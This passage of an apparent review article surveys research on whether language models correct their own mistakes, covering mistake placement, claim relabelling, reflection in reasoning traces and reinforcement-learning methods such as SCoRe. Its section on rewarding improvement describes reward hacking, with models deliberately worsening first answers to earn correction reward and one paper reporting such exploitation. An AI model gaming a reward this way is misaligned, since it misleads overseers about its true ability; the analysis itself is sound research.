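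Both rates measure how often the final answer is correct, not how often the model notices the mistake. When the mistake is in the user's message, the model can ignore it and solve the problem from the beginning. When the mistake is in its own turn, the model has to abandon a solution that it seems to have finished. The gap between the rates therefore reflects both failures to notice the mistake and failures to start again.

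### What "Wait" changes

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, which would take it from 64.5% to about 7%. "But" and "However" helped less. On GSM8K-SC, they raised accuracy from 18.3% to about 60%, while "Wait" raised it to 79.6%. The models could therefore correct many mistakes they had left alone.

It is less clear why adding "Wait" works. In Tsui's printed example, the model's turn reads "The answer is 3", and the model ends the turn there. When the mistake is in a user's message, the model has to write something because its reply can't be empty. Adding "Wait" forces the model to keep writing too. But all three words also signal an objection, so the results don't separate the effect of continuing from that of the objection.

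"Wait" may also work as a hint that the reply contains a mistake. In ordinary writing, it usually comes just before a correction, and Tsui added it only to replies that contained a mistake. A fair test would also add it to correct replies and count how many the model then made wrong.

A second experiment changed the models' behaviour without adding any words. Tsui recorded the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at the last word of each mistake, and took the average difference between mistakes placed in the user's message and the same mistakes placed in the model's own output. Shifting the activations towards their values for the user's message raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size left it at 1.9%. The improved accuracy was still well under half of the 65.2% that Llama reached when the mistake was in the user's message.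 Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so the word seems to work in a different way.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In the collections of example responses that developers commonly use to train chatbots, the typical response contains none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "Hold on". In two collections generated by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words per response, though some of the difference is because reasoning traces are much longer. Better evidence is that further training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces cut its blind spot by 76.0%.

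### Mistakes the models really made

Planted mistakes may be easier to correct than a model's own. Tsui tested this on three models of seven or eight billion parameters, using their own wrong solutions from the benchmarks *ProcessBench* and RewardBench 2. The models had left these mistakes uncorrected, so their success rate in their own turn was zero by definition. When the same solutions appeared in a user's message, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases.

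These rates are far below those for planted mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B reached the right answer on 89.5% of GSM8K-SC problems with the planted mistake in the user's message, but on only 6.4% of the ProcessBench problems it had itself got wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 65.2% and 9.9%. ProcessBench includes olympiad problems, which are harder than anything in GSM8K-SC, but leaving out its two hardest parts raised the rates only to about 12%.

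Much of the difference probably comes from how the problems were selected. An experimenter can plant a mistake in the solution to any problem, including the many that a model would normally solve. A model's own mistakes come only from problems it got wrong, and it may lack the knowledge to solve many of those.

Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of mistakes that the models had the knowledge to catch. It is a weaker bound on their ability to notice mistakes, because some of the right answers may have come from solving the problem again rather than from finding an error in the solution shown.

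Injection can therefore show that the same text has different effects in different places and that a model sometimes fails to use an ability it has, but not how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use. Tsui likewise describes the size of the 64.5% gap as a property of the controlled design.

Planted and natural mistakes might differ less when the mistake is an extraneous solution, because the same check, substituting the answer into the original equation, reveals both. A tester could collect responses in which models gave {3, −2} for √(x + 6) = x without prompting, show each response in a user's message to the model that wrote it, and compare the results with those for planted copies. None of Tsui's datasets targets missing substitution checks.

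### Changing the label on a claim

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, examined whether a model is more likely to reject a claim when it is labelled as coming from an outside source. They tested nine models on arithmetic problems and two kinds of logic puzzle, in 12 combinations of model and task with 30 problems each. They took a model's reasoning on a problem, added a block of "thought" with one wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and let the model continue for two turns. They kept only the problems on which the model left the claim uncorrected.

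The model then received an instruction to audit its reasoning and identify and correct any intermediate result that looked wrong. In the baseline, it received only this instruction. In four other conditions, an identical copy of the claim came before the instruction. The copy appeared as a user's message, a user's message beginning "Wait", a calculator's output, or an entry in a block of the system message labelled "memory".

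In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one of these labels significantly raised the rate at which the model explicitly rejected the claim. The largest gain in each of the ten ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points, and nine of the ten still had a significant gain after correcting for the number of comparisons. In the other two of the 12 combinations, the models already rejected the claim in about 67% and 77% of baseline trials, which left less room for improvement.

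The choice of label mattered a great deal, so an outside label alone is not enough to make a model object. On arithmetic, Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected the claim in the baseline. It rejected the copy in 86.7% of trials when the label was "memory", but in only 3.3% when the copy appeared as a calculator's output.

### Is repeating the claim enough?

The original claim stayed in the model's reasoning, so the model saw it twice in each of the four conditions. The second copy came just before the instruction and singled out the claim that the model needed to reject. Chen and colleagues tested these alternative explanations with Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic. The table combines several of their controls and shows how often the model explicitly rejected the claim, in percent.

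| Second copy of the claim | Explicit rejection |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7 |
| Inside the model's own reasoning | 23.3 |
| In square brackets | 33.3 |
| After "NOTE:" | 36.7 |
| Between plain tags, with no role label | 40.0 |
| In the system message, with a nonsense tag | 30.0 |
| In the system message, tagged "context" | 53.3 |
| In the system message, tagged "retrieved" | 63.3 |
| In the system message, tagged "memory" | 70.0 |

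Repeating the claim inside the model's reasoning added 6.7 points, or two problems out of 30, which could easily be chance. The "memory" copy had the same words at the same point but added 53.3 points. Repetition therefore explains little of the effect for Qwen2.5-72B. Chen and colleagues report the control only for this model, so repetition may explain more of the effect in others.

The other controls suggest that the role label does not explain the whole gain. Brackets or plain tags added 17 to 23 points without any role label. Placing the claim in the system message with a nonsense tag did no better, although the "memory" condition used the same role. The rest of the gain seems to depend on a tag that describes the claim as stored or retrieved information.

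Chen and colleagues argue that the model needs a separate statement that it can name and reject, a property they call addressability. This fits the gains from brackets and tags. But the experimenters always copied the wrong claim, never a correct one, so the results don't show whether the models could distinguish wrong claims from correct ones. *Self-Correction Bench* needs the same control for "Wait".

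The gain also depended on the wording of the audit instruction. Across five versions, the "memory" label added between 6.7 and 53.3 points for Qwen2.5-72B. The largest gain came from the version used in the main experiment. The smallest came from a version that told the model to point out any wrong value by name, which doubled the baseline to 33.3% and lowered the "memory" result to 40.0%.

### Silent repair

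The study counted a correction only if the model named the wrong claim and rejected it. A model can also make an error and then reach the right answer without mentioning the mistake, which is called silent repair. To see how common this was, the researchers also graded two models' final answers on arithmetic. All figures are percentages of 30 problems.

| Second copy of the claim | Qwen2.5-72B: explicit rejection | Right final answer | Llama-3.3-70B: explicit rejection | Right final answer |
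|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 70.0 |
| User's message | 43.3 | 86.7 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| Calculator output | 43.3 | 76.7 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| "Memory" | 70.0 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 56.7 |

Without a second copy, Llama never explicitly rejected the claim but gave the right final answer 70.0% of the time. With the "memory" copy added, Llama often rejected the claim explicitly, but its final accuracy was 13.3 points lower. No difference in final accuracy was statistically significant for either model. With only 30 problems, the study could have missed a moderate improvement or decline, but it gives no evidence that relabelling a claim leads to more right answers.

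Some of these silent repairs may not have been repairs. The model's earlier reasoning stayed in the conversation, so the model could sometimes have used that reasoning to reach the right answer without relying on the planted claim.

Counting only explicit rejections can make a useful review look harmful. In a separate run with Qwen2.5-72B, Self-Refine lowered the rate of explicit rejection from 30.0% to 6.7%. Chen and colleagues explain that Self-Refine led the model to solve the problem again and reach right answers without naming the wrong claim. For √(x + 6) = x, a model that changes {3, −2} to {3} without comment has corrected its answer, but this kind of grading would give it no credit. Explicit rejection matters more when a person or another program needs to know that an earlier result was wrong.

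Tsui found that where a mistake appeared had a large effect on final answers, while Chen and colleagues found no clear effect. The audit instruction in the later study may explain the difference. In Tsui's test, Llama-3.3-70B reached the right answer on 27.5% of GSM8K-SC problems when the mistake was in its own turn and it had no instruction to review its work. The same model reached the right answer on 70.0% of problems with the audit instruction in Chen and colleagues' study. This comparison is only suggestive because the problems and the planted mistakes differed. But if a simple instruction already leads a model to solve the problem again, fewer wrong answers remain for a new label to correct.

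### Being able to check without checking

Models don't reliably check claims from outside either. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) used separate trials to measure whether a model could solve a problem, whether it could judge a proposed answer, and whether it adopted that answer when a user or a tool proposed it. In the running example, a model would have to solve √(x + 6) = x, say whether −2 satisfies the equation, and solve the equation after a calculator has reported −2.

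One of their tests used logic problems, each a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". A solution had to set each letter to true or false so that all the conditions held. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one is much easier because it only requires going through the list, much like substituting a candidate solution into an equation.

The researchers proposed assignments that broke at least one condition. Twelve models from the Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families adopted them in 93% to 100% of trials. When the models judged the same assignments in separate trials, where they could write out their working, eleven rejected at least 90% of them and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. Qwen3-32B adopted every invalid assignment when solving but rejected every one when checking.

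High rejection rates alone don't prove that a model can check, because this part of the test contained only invalid assignments. A second test included both conditions that held and conditions that failed, so guessing would score 50%. Eleven models scored between 67% and 100%, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 53%. Most of the models could therefore check to some extent, though not always as well as their rejection rates suggest.

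Kawada and Kellis write that models adopt candidates "even after internally verifying their invalidity". But the model rejected the candidates in a separate trial, so it had no record of that verdict when it was solving the problem. It may never have run the check while solving, which is a different failure from finding an error and ignoring it.

How much working a model writes out seems to affect whether it catches errors. Llama-3.1-70B rejected 97.2% of the invalid assignments when it could write out its working but only 0.2% when it had to answer in one word. In further tests on physics and molecular biology, the models could use up to 4,096 tokens of working to solve a problem, but ten of the twelve typically used 33 or fewer. Gemma-4-31B, which typically used more, adopted wrong answers in 45% of the third of its responses with the least working and 21% of the third with the most. The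 study didn't set the length of each response, so other differences between the trials could explain part of this fall.

Chen and colleagues found lower adoption rates under different conditions. Their models adopted wrong claims from outside at most 3.3% of the time, but they had already solved the problems correctly, and a neutral audit instruction followed the claim. An instruction to treat the "memory" as true and not verify it raised the rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 3.3% to 70%. In the logic test, the models had to produce a solution to a problem that they often couldn't solve. Ministral-3B solved only 2.6% of the problems without help, so it could rarely find a correct assignment to replace the proposed one. In the running example, a model that rejects −2 can still answer 3.

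Kawada and Kellis also found that, on arithmetic problems, models were more likely to adopt a wrong answer if they had given it a higher probability before anyone proposed it. This may help explain why the models Tsui tested rarely corrected their own natural mistakes even when those mistakes appeared in a user's message, since moving a mistake doesn't remove whatever made it seem likely.

A final experiment looked for an internal check on the last digit of an answer. The last digit of a sum or product is easy to work out and can quickly rule out some wrong answers. For example, 4 × 28 + 15 equals 127, so the last digit rules out 138 but not 137. A simple classifier could tell from a model's activations whether a proposed answer had the right last digit, with 84.0% accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B and 75.2% for Gemma-4-E4B. Altering the activations along the classifier's direction raised Gemma's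 acceptance rate for proposed answers from 37.0% to 53.0%. It had no clear effect on Llama, which suggests that the information had little influence on Llama's answers, even though it was at least as easy to read there as in Gemma.

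## Do reasoning models correct themselves while they think?

The best-known example of a model apparently correcting itself mid-solution involves a radical equation. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model it had trained by rewarding right answers. Its report included part of the model's attempt to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squared the equation, then wrote "Wait" and began to re-evaluate its steps. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment".

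Squaring twice gives four candidates, only one of which is a solution. With a = 3, the candidates are 1, −2 and roughly 2.30 and −1.30, and the solution is 1. Checking the candidates would have been useful, but the printed excerpt stops before the final answer, so it doesn't show whether the re-evaluation helped. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) points out that such examples suggested reasoning models have an intrinsic capacity for self-correction. Testing whether they do requires a way to count reflections and see what they change.

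### Three ways to count reflection

Suppose a trace for √(x + 6) = x reads: "So x = 3 or x = −2. Substituting gives √9 = 3, which holds, and √4 = 2, which is not −2. The answer is 3." The model has caught an extraneous solution, but some methods would not count this as a reflection.

The easiest method is to search for keywords. *ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) split traces at blank lines and labelled a paragraph as reflection if it contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me check". The trace above has no such phrase, so a keyword search would miss the check. By the keyword measure, reflection made up 23.2% of the reasoning tokens on GSM8K and 35.9% on MATH-500 for a Llama model with eight billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

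A judge model can recognise a check by its content. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 sorted sentences into eight types, including "explore", "implement" and "verify", and agreed with human labels on 86.3% of 7,067 sentences. Finer distinctions are harder. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a judge was 80.6% accurate at picking out reflections that merely affirm earlier work, and had trouble with those that only repeated an earlier conclusion.

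Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, looked at answers instead of wording. They used a language model to extract every line of a trace that gave a provisional answer, and a program marked each answer right or wrong. They counted the text between one provisional answer and the next as a reflection. Human reviewers approved about 94% of 426 extracted answers, but they saw only those answers, so the review doesn't show how many the extractor missed.

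This method works poorly for equations with several candidate solutions. The extractor was told to record two answers on the same line separately, so it could record "So x = 3 or x = −2" as two provisional answers, a right one followed by a wrong one, with no reflection between them. If it instead treated the line as unfinished work, the first provisional answer would be the final 3, and the substitution check would not count as reflection.

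### Most reflections confirm an answer

Kang and colleagues applied their method to eight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model wrote 3,427 responses to problems from five sources: MATH-500, OlympiadBench, the AMC competition, and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a harder American competition.

They called a reflection confirmatory if it repeated the previous answer, whether right or wrong, and corrective if it changed a wrong answer to a right one. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and in most cases less than 2% were corrective. The rest replaced one wrong answer with another or a right answer with a wrong one.

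The text after the first provisional answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, though token counts in an appendix imply about 15% to 41%. This text raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Models reflected more on easier problems. Qwen3-8B averaged 6.9 provisional answers per response on MATH-500 but only 3.7 on the harder AIME 2025.

Kang and colleagues conclude that final accuracy depends mainly on the first answer. This fits the totals, but it doesn't imply that the models were poor at correcting errors.

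### How many wrong answers did the models repair?

Most reflections start from a right answer, which the model can at best confirm. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B's first answer was wrong in 7.8% of responses, and each response contained about six reflections. In 100 responses there would be about 594 reflections and eight wrong first answers. Even if the model corrected all eight, only 1.3% of its reflections would be corrective, so a share below 2% is compatible with the model correcting every wrong first answer.

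The gain in accuracy is more informative when divided by the share of first answers that were wrong. If 80% of first answers are right, a gain of 3 points means the model repaired a net 15% of the wrong ones. The share it actually repaired, the Critique Score, may be higher, because any right answers that the model changed to wrong ones reduce the gain.

Averaged over the five benchmarks, net repair ranged from about 7% to 19% across the eight models. It differed greatly between benchmarks, as the results for two of the models show (all figures are percentages).

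| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B: first answer right | Final answer right | Net repair | DeepSeek-R1-0528: first answer right | Final answer right | Net repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 2 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 4 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9 | 70.8 | 9 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 3 |
| AMC | 91.6 | 92.8 | 14 | 96.4 | 95.8 | −17 |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7 | 80.3 | 28 | 78.4 | 82.6 | 19 |
| MATH-500 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 67 | 95.2 | 98.4 | 67 |

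The negative figure for AMC comes from a net loss of only two answers in 332 responses. Both models corrected about two thirds of their wrong first answers on MATH-500, but fewer than one in ten on AIME.

One explanation is that errors on easier problems are easier to fix. Another is that some of the recorded repairs only completed an answer that was correct so far. AIME answers are always whole numbers, but MATH-500 also asks for expressions, intervals and lists. A marking program could reject an unfinished version of a correct answer, then record a repair when the model completed it. Kang and colleagues don't report how many repairs were of this kind.

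Their method also leaves out everything before the first provisional answer, where the models wrote more than half of their tokens. If a model tests 3 and −2 before it proposes any answer, the check contributes to the accuracy of the first answer. Some of what they attribute to a good first try may therefore be earlier self-correction.

### Cutting reflection short

Stopping a model early tests more directly how much its later reflections help. Kang and colleagues trained a small detector to identify the first provisional answer in Qwen3-8B's reasoning and stopped the reasoning there. This cut token use by 29.9% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%.

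The error rate rose by a quarter, from 15.3% to 19.1%, though they describe the drop in accuracy as modest. On MATH-500, the error rate more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%. A more selective version let the model continue to its third provisional answer on problems that seemed likely to need it. This raised accuracy to 81.8% and still saved 24.5% of the tokens.

Yan and colleagues found that responses with more reflection were less accurate, but they warn that harder questions prompt more reflection. To separate the effect of reflection from that of difficulty, they varied how much the same model reflected on the same questions by shifting its internal activations at the start of each paragraph, much as Zhou and colleagues did to make evaluators stricter.

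The effect depended on the model. At the strongest setting, QwQ-32B lost 0.14 points on GSM8K and 0.34 on MATH-500, while using 32.4% and 20.9% fewer tokens. The Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs fell 3.84 points on MATH-500, from 85.98% to 82.14%. Yan and colleagues also compared three sizes of model from one family and found that the larger ones kept their accuracy better when they reflected less. The intervention makes reflection less frequent but doesn't necessarily remove it, so QwQ-32B's small losses show only that it could do without some of its reflection.

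Liu and colleagues noticed that models tend to be less confident about the first word of a reflection that merely affirms earlier work. To target only these reflections, which seemed the least useful, they blocked "Wait" whenever the model gave it a low probability. Across five models, this shortened responses by 8.4% to 18.7% with little or no loss of accuracy.

### What models learn from reflective traces

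Kang and colleagues investigated why training on long, reflective traces makes models more accurate if reflections after an answer rarely change it. They collected correct solutions in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They made six training sets of 28 million tokens each by cutting these solutions at the first provisional answer for the first set, at the second for the second set, and so on up to the sixth. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set.

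Models trained on the longest versions of solutions written by Qwen3-8B scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later reflections for 0.30. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions, first answers contributed 2.65 points and reflections 1.15. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra reflections in the longer versions showed the models more ways of solving each problem.

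The models could hardly have learned to repair errors from these training sets. Every solution reached the right answer wherever it was cut, so the reflections must almost always have confirmed an answer that was already right.

In a second experiment, training on examples of correction did not make the models better at correcting themselves. For about 6,000 problems, the researchers had one solution that repaired a wrong answer and one that only confirmed a right answer. They varied the share of repairing solutions in the training data from 0% to 100%. The chance that a right answer followed a wrong provisional one stayed at about 5% or 6% for Llama and 4% or 5% for Qwen.

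Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger one, while the contribution of later reflections grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

### How rare is an "aha moment"?

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for sudden changes of strategy, a narrower category than reflection. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning and saved checkpoints (copies of each model) during training. All three models attempted problems from MATH-500. Qwen2.5-1.5B also attempted cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a grid to free one of them. The models produced more than a million traces in total.

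They define an "aha moment" for a particular problem and checkpoint by three conditions:

- At every earlier checkpoint, the model rarely or never solved the problem.
- At every earlier checkpoint, it rarely changed strategy partway through a trace.
- At this checkpoint, traces with a change of strategy are right more often than traces overall, so P(right | change) − P(right) exceeds a chosen threshold.

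Such events were very rare. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500, a search over different thresholds found them in 0.05% to 0.57% of problem-checkpoint combinations, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the model's responses. At two of the four levels of randomness, changes of strategy in these supposed aha moments were associated with lower accuracy on average, even though the third condition should have ruled this out.

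The definition describes a model suddenly gaining an ability during training, which is much narrower than correcting a mistake. A model that usually solves √(x + 6) = x could still propose −2, test it and withdraw it. That would be a correction, but it would fail the first condition because the model could already solve the problem.

### Do changes of strategy lower accuracy?

The researchers also counted every change of strategy, whether or not it met the three conditions. A trace counted if it contained a cue such as "wait" or "actually" and GPT-4o judged that the model had materially revised its earlier reasoning. Such shifts appeared in 6.31% of traces. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, traces with a shift were right 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for those without one.

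That comparison is misleading because it pools three very different tasks. About 83% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's shifted traces came from Rush Hour, and the model solved almost none of those puzzles, with or without a shift. The results for MATH-500 alone are more useful. The last column compares traces for the same problem. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | Traces with a shift | Right without a shift | Right with a shift | Raw gap | Gap within the same problem |
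|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.65 | 32.7 | 14.4 | −18.4 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.50 | 66.1 | 28.2 | −37.9 | −8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.04 | 45.7 | 28.2 | −17.6 | −5.3 |

Harder problems therefore explain much of the lower accuracy, but not all of it. The remaining gap doesn't show that changing strategy causes errors, because even on the same problem, a model may be more likely to change strategy when an attempt has already gone wrong. The change could improve its chances and still leave it less accurate than on attempts where nothing went wrong.

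The setup may also have hidden some corrections. The prompt included instructions to check for extraneous roots and to finish by substituting the result into the original conditions. A model that followed these instructions and discarded −2 would be carrying out its plan rather than changing it. Under its rubric, GPT-4o might have counted the rejection of −2 as a revision if the model introduced it with "Wait". Human annotators had stricter instructions to count only a change of method. They checked only 20 traces, so their agreement with GPT-4o offers limited reassurance.

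The prompt also limited each response to 750 tokens, whereas the reasoning models that Kang and colleagues studied averaged between about 5,000 and 16,000. This limit may explain why DeepSeek-R1, which d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro included for comparison, solved only 54.3% of problems in traces without a shift, when it normally solves well over 90% of similar problems. They also report two conflicting shift rates for it, at most 0.25% in the text and 4.96% in a table. Their results are better evidence about small models writing short solutions than about large reasoning models.

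### Prompting a model to reconsider

Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%, when researchers prompted it to reconsider. After the model answered, they queried it again with an added line: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Across 320,000 pairs of responses, 50,574 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong.

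By those counts, the model corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and changed about 23% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose because it had started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that started at 80% accuracy would fall to about 66%.

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro take the result as evidence that uncertainty can prompt productive reflection, since the gains were larger on responses where the model had been less certain. But those responses also have the most wrong answers to repair. The other cues they tried had similar meanings, so comparing the cues can't separate the effect of being told to reconsider from that of a second pass.

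### Checking after the answer

Some reasoning models reach an answer and then check it in a separate round. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, December 2025) examined this stage in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. DeepSeek-R1 turned five wrong answers into right ones, but all five changes were to format. QwQ corrected none of its wrong answers and made three right ones wrong. Most of the checks largely repeated the earlier reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 rarely identified why an attempt had failed.

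Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which one of the two models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut the trace after the first wrong answer and used instructions and examples to make the model look for the cause of the error, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. The model reached the right answer in 43 cases (69%).

As in the experiments that relied on an answer key, the researchers chose only cases they knew to be wrong, so the model had no right answers that it could change to wrong ones. They also didn't compare the guided reflection with simply having the model try again from the same point.

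The findings about superficial checking in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ may also not hold for newer models. Chen and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with MiniMax-M2, which solved 93.85% of the mathematics problems and wrote about three times as many steps per response as DeepSeek-R1. In MiniMax-M2's traces, a larger share of self-monitoring was associated with correct answers, which was not true of the earlier models. This is only a correlation, and MiniMax-M2 still rarely analysed the causes of its errors.

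### What hidden traces prevent outsiders from measuring

None of these studies measures self-correction in the reasoning traces of the leading commercial models of 2026. Most of the evidence comes from open models because researchers can read their full traces. Developers of commercial systems often hide the full trace and return only a final response.

The visible response is a poor substitute for the reasoning trace. Li and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1's complete output with the visible output of OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini on the same 100 problems. Verification took up 10.2% of DeepSeek-R1's tokens, compared with 4.3% and 4.7% of the visible tokens from the two OpenAI models. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, spent 4.8% on verification. The visible responses were also much shorter, averaging 563 and 1,027 tokens, compared with 9,250 for DeepSeek-R1. Judged by its visible text,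 o1-mini hardly explored or checked anything, but it may have done that work in the hidden part.

If a model answers 3 to √(x + 6) = x, an outsider can't tell whether it first proposed {3, −2} and then withdrew −2. Without the first provisional answer, outsiders can't count how many wrong answers the model corrected, or stop the reasoning just after that answer to see what the rest contributes.

They can still test final answers with matched equations, and if a system offers different levels of reasoning, they can compare its accuracy at each level. Higher accuracy with more reasoning would show that the extra computation helped, but not whether it produced better first answers or more corrections. A developer could show which it was without releasing any traces, by publishing the accuracy of first and final answers and the number of answers that changed from wrong to right and from right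 to wrong.

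## What happens when models are trained to correct themselves?

Kang and colleagues found that training on reflective traces mainly improved models' first answers. Other researchers have tried to train self-correction directly with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model writes many responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely, so what the model learns depends on exactly what earns the reward.

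### Why rewarding improvement can backfire

An obvious reward for self-correction is the gain between two attempts, r₂ − r₁, where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model can raise this gain by improving its second answer or by making its first answer worse. For √(x + 6) = x, a model that answers {3} twice gets a reward of 0, while a model that could have answered {3} immediately but first gives {3, −2} and then withdraws −2 gets a reward of 1.

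The table shows how this might look on 1,000 problems.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 700 | 400 |
| Right answers kept | 690 | 400 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 60 | 350 |
| Final answer right | 750 | 750 |
| Gain between attempts | 5 points | 35 points |

After training, the gain from self-correction is seven times larger, but the model solves no more problems because its first answers are less accurate. The Critique Score rises from 20% to 58% and the Confidence Level from 98.6% to 100%, so even the two rates that separate the four outcomes make the training look successful unless the reader also checks first-answer accuracy.

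*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) describes a reward for correcting a flawed first answer and reports that models exploited it in the authors' own code. The authors now check that first-answer accuracy doesn't fall, comparing versions of the model at the same point in training. They treat this as a check, not a result, because training raised first-answer accuracy in every version, including one without the reward.

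### SCoRe

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called SCoRe. The model solves a problem, is told that its solution might contain an error, and answers again. During training, a program compares both answers with the answer key. During testing, the model revises its answer without help from this comparison, so its self-correction is intrinsic.

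The first obstacle was that the model soon stopped changing its answers when only the second answer was rewarded. Both attempts improved together, rather than the first being spoiled. On the training problems, giving the best possible answer and repeating it earned as much reward as correcting a mistake. Models fine-tuned on examples of corrections also tended not to edit their answers.

SCoRe uses two stages of training to try to teach a model to correct its answers rather than only improve its first attempts. The first stage rewards the second attempt and penalises the model if its first attempts drift from those of the original model. The model gets little reward for improving its first attempt, so it has to learn to improve its answer on the second.

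The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁) to the second, with α = 10. The second attempt therefore earns r₂ + 10(r₂ − r₁):

| Outcome | Reward for the second attempt |
|---|---|
| Right answer kept | 1 |
| Right answer lost | −10 |
| Wrong answer repaired | 11 |
| Still wrong | 0 |

The bonus gives the model no direct incentive to spoil its first attempt because, according to an appendix, each attempt receives credit only for its own immediate reward. The first attempt earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, whatever happens next. If it also received credit for the bonus, two right answers would earn 2 in total and a repair would earn 11, so the model would have an incentive to get the first attempt wrong.

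Under this rule, a right second answer always earns 11 more than a wrong one, whether the first answer was right (1 against −10) or wrong (11 against 0). The bonus therefore gives a model as much incentive to keep a right answer as to repair a wrong one. Its main effect is to make the second attempt count for more than the first.

### What improved under SCoRe

Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 problems from MATH and Gemini 1.0 Pro on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. The table gives percentages of all problems.

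| | MATH: original | MATH: SCoRe | HumanEval: original | HumanEval: SCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 52.6 | 60.0 | 53.7 | 52.4 |
| Wrong answer repaired | 4.6 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 15.2 |
| Right answer lost | 15.8 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Final answer right | 41.4 | 64.4 | 56.7 | 64.6 |

On MATH, SCoRe moved the change in accuracy between attempts from −11.2 points to +4.4, which the paper reports as a 15.6-point gain in self-correction. Of those points, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and 1.2, or six problems, came from correcting more wrong answers. The original model had changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones, perhaps because the instruction hinted at an error. On this benchmark, SCoRe mainly taught the model to give better first answers and keep them.

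On HumanEval, by contrast, the model corrected 32% of its wrong first answers, up from 17%. First-answer accuracy fell slightly, as in the invented example, but final accuracy rose by 7.9 points, so worse first answers can't explain the improvement.

The original model is a weak baseline because review made it so much worse on MATH. A version that Kumar and colleagues trained to answer only once got 61.8% right on its first attempt. SCoRe got 64.4% after a second response, which is 2.6 points higher, or 13 problems. Without the first stage of training, SCoRe's final accuracy was 61.4%, and without the bonus it was 62.6%. These differences are small enough that chance may account for some of them.

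SCoRe did well in a comparison at equal compute. Voting among 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while revising each of 16 solutions and then voting raised it by 10.5. Mirzaei found no such advantage for review in models without this training.

The method may not suit small models. In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried the method's first stage on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the reward collapsed to zero. Of the model's wrong second answers, 93% were nearly identical to the first. They suggest that, because the answers were so similar, the penalty for changing the first also limited changes to the second.

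### Other ways to protect the first answer

Cho and colleagues replaced the penalty with a reward that also gives some credit for the first answer, γr₁ + (r₂ − r₁) with γ = 0.5, which simplifies to r₂ − 0.5r₁. They intended this to keep the model from worsening its first answer. But two right answers receive 0.5, while a wrong answer followed by a right one receives 1. Because both attempts are credited with the total, the model still gets a higher reward for failing first and then correcting itself. This incentive is weaker than when only the gain is rewarded and two right answers receive nothing, but it would disappear only if γ were at least 1.

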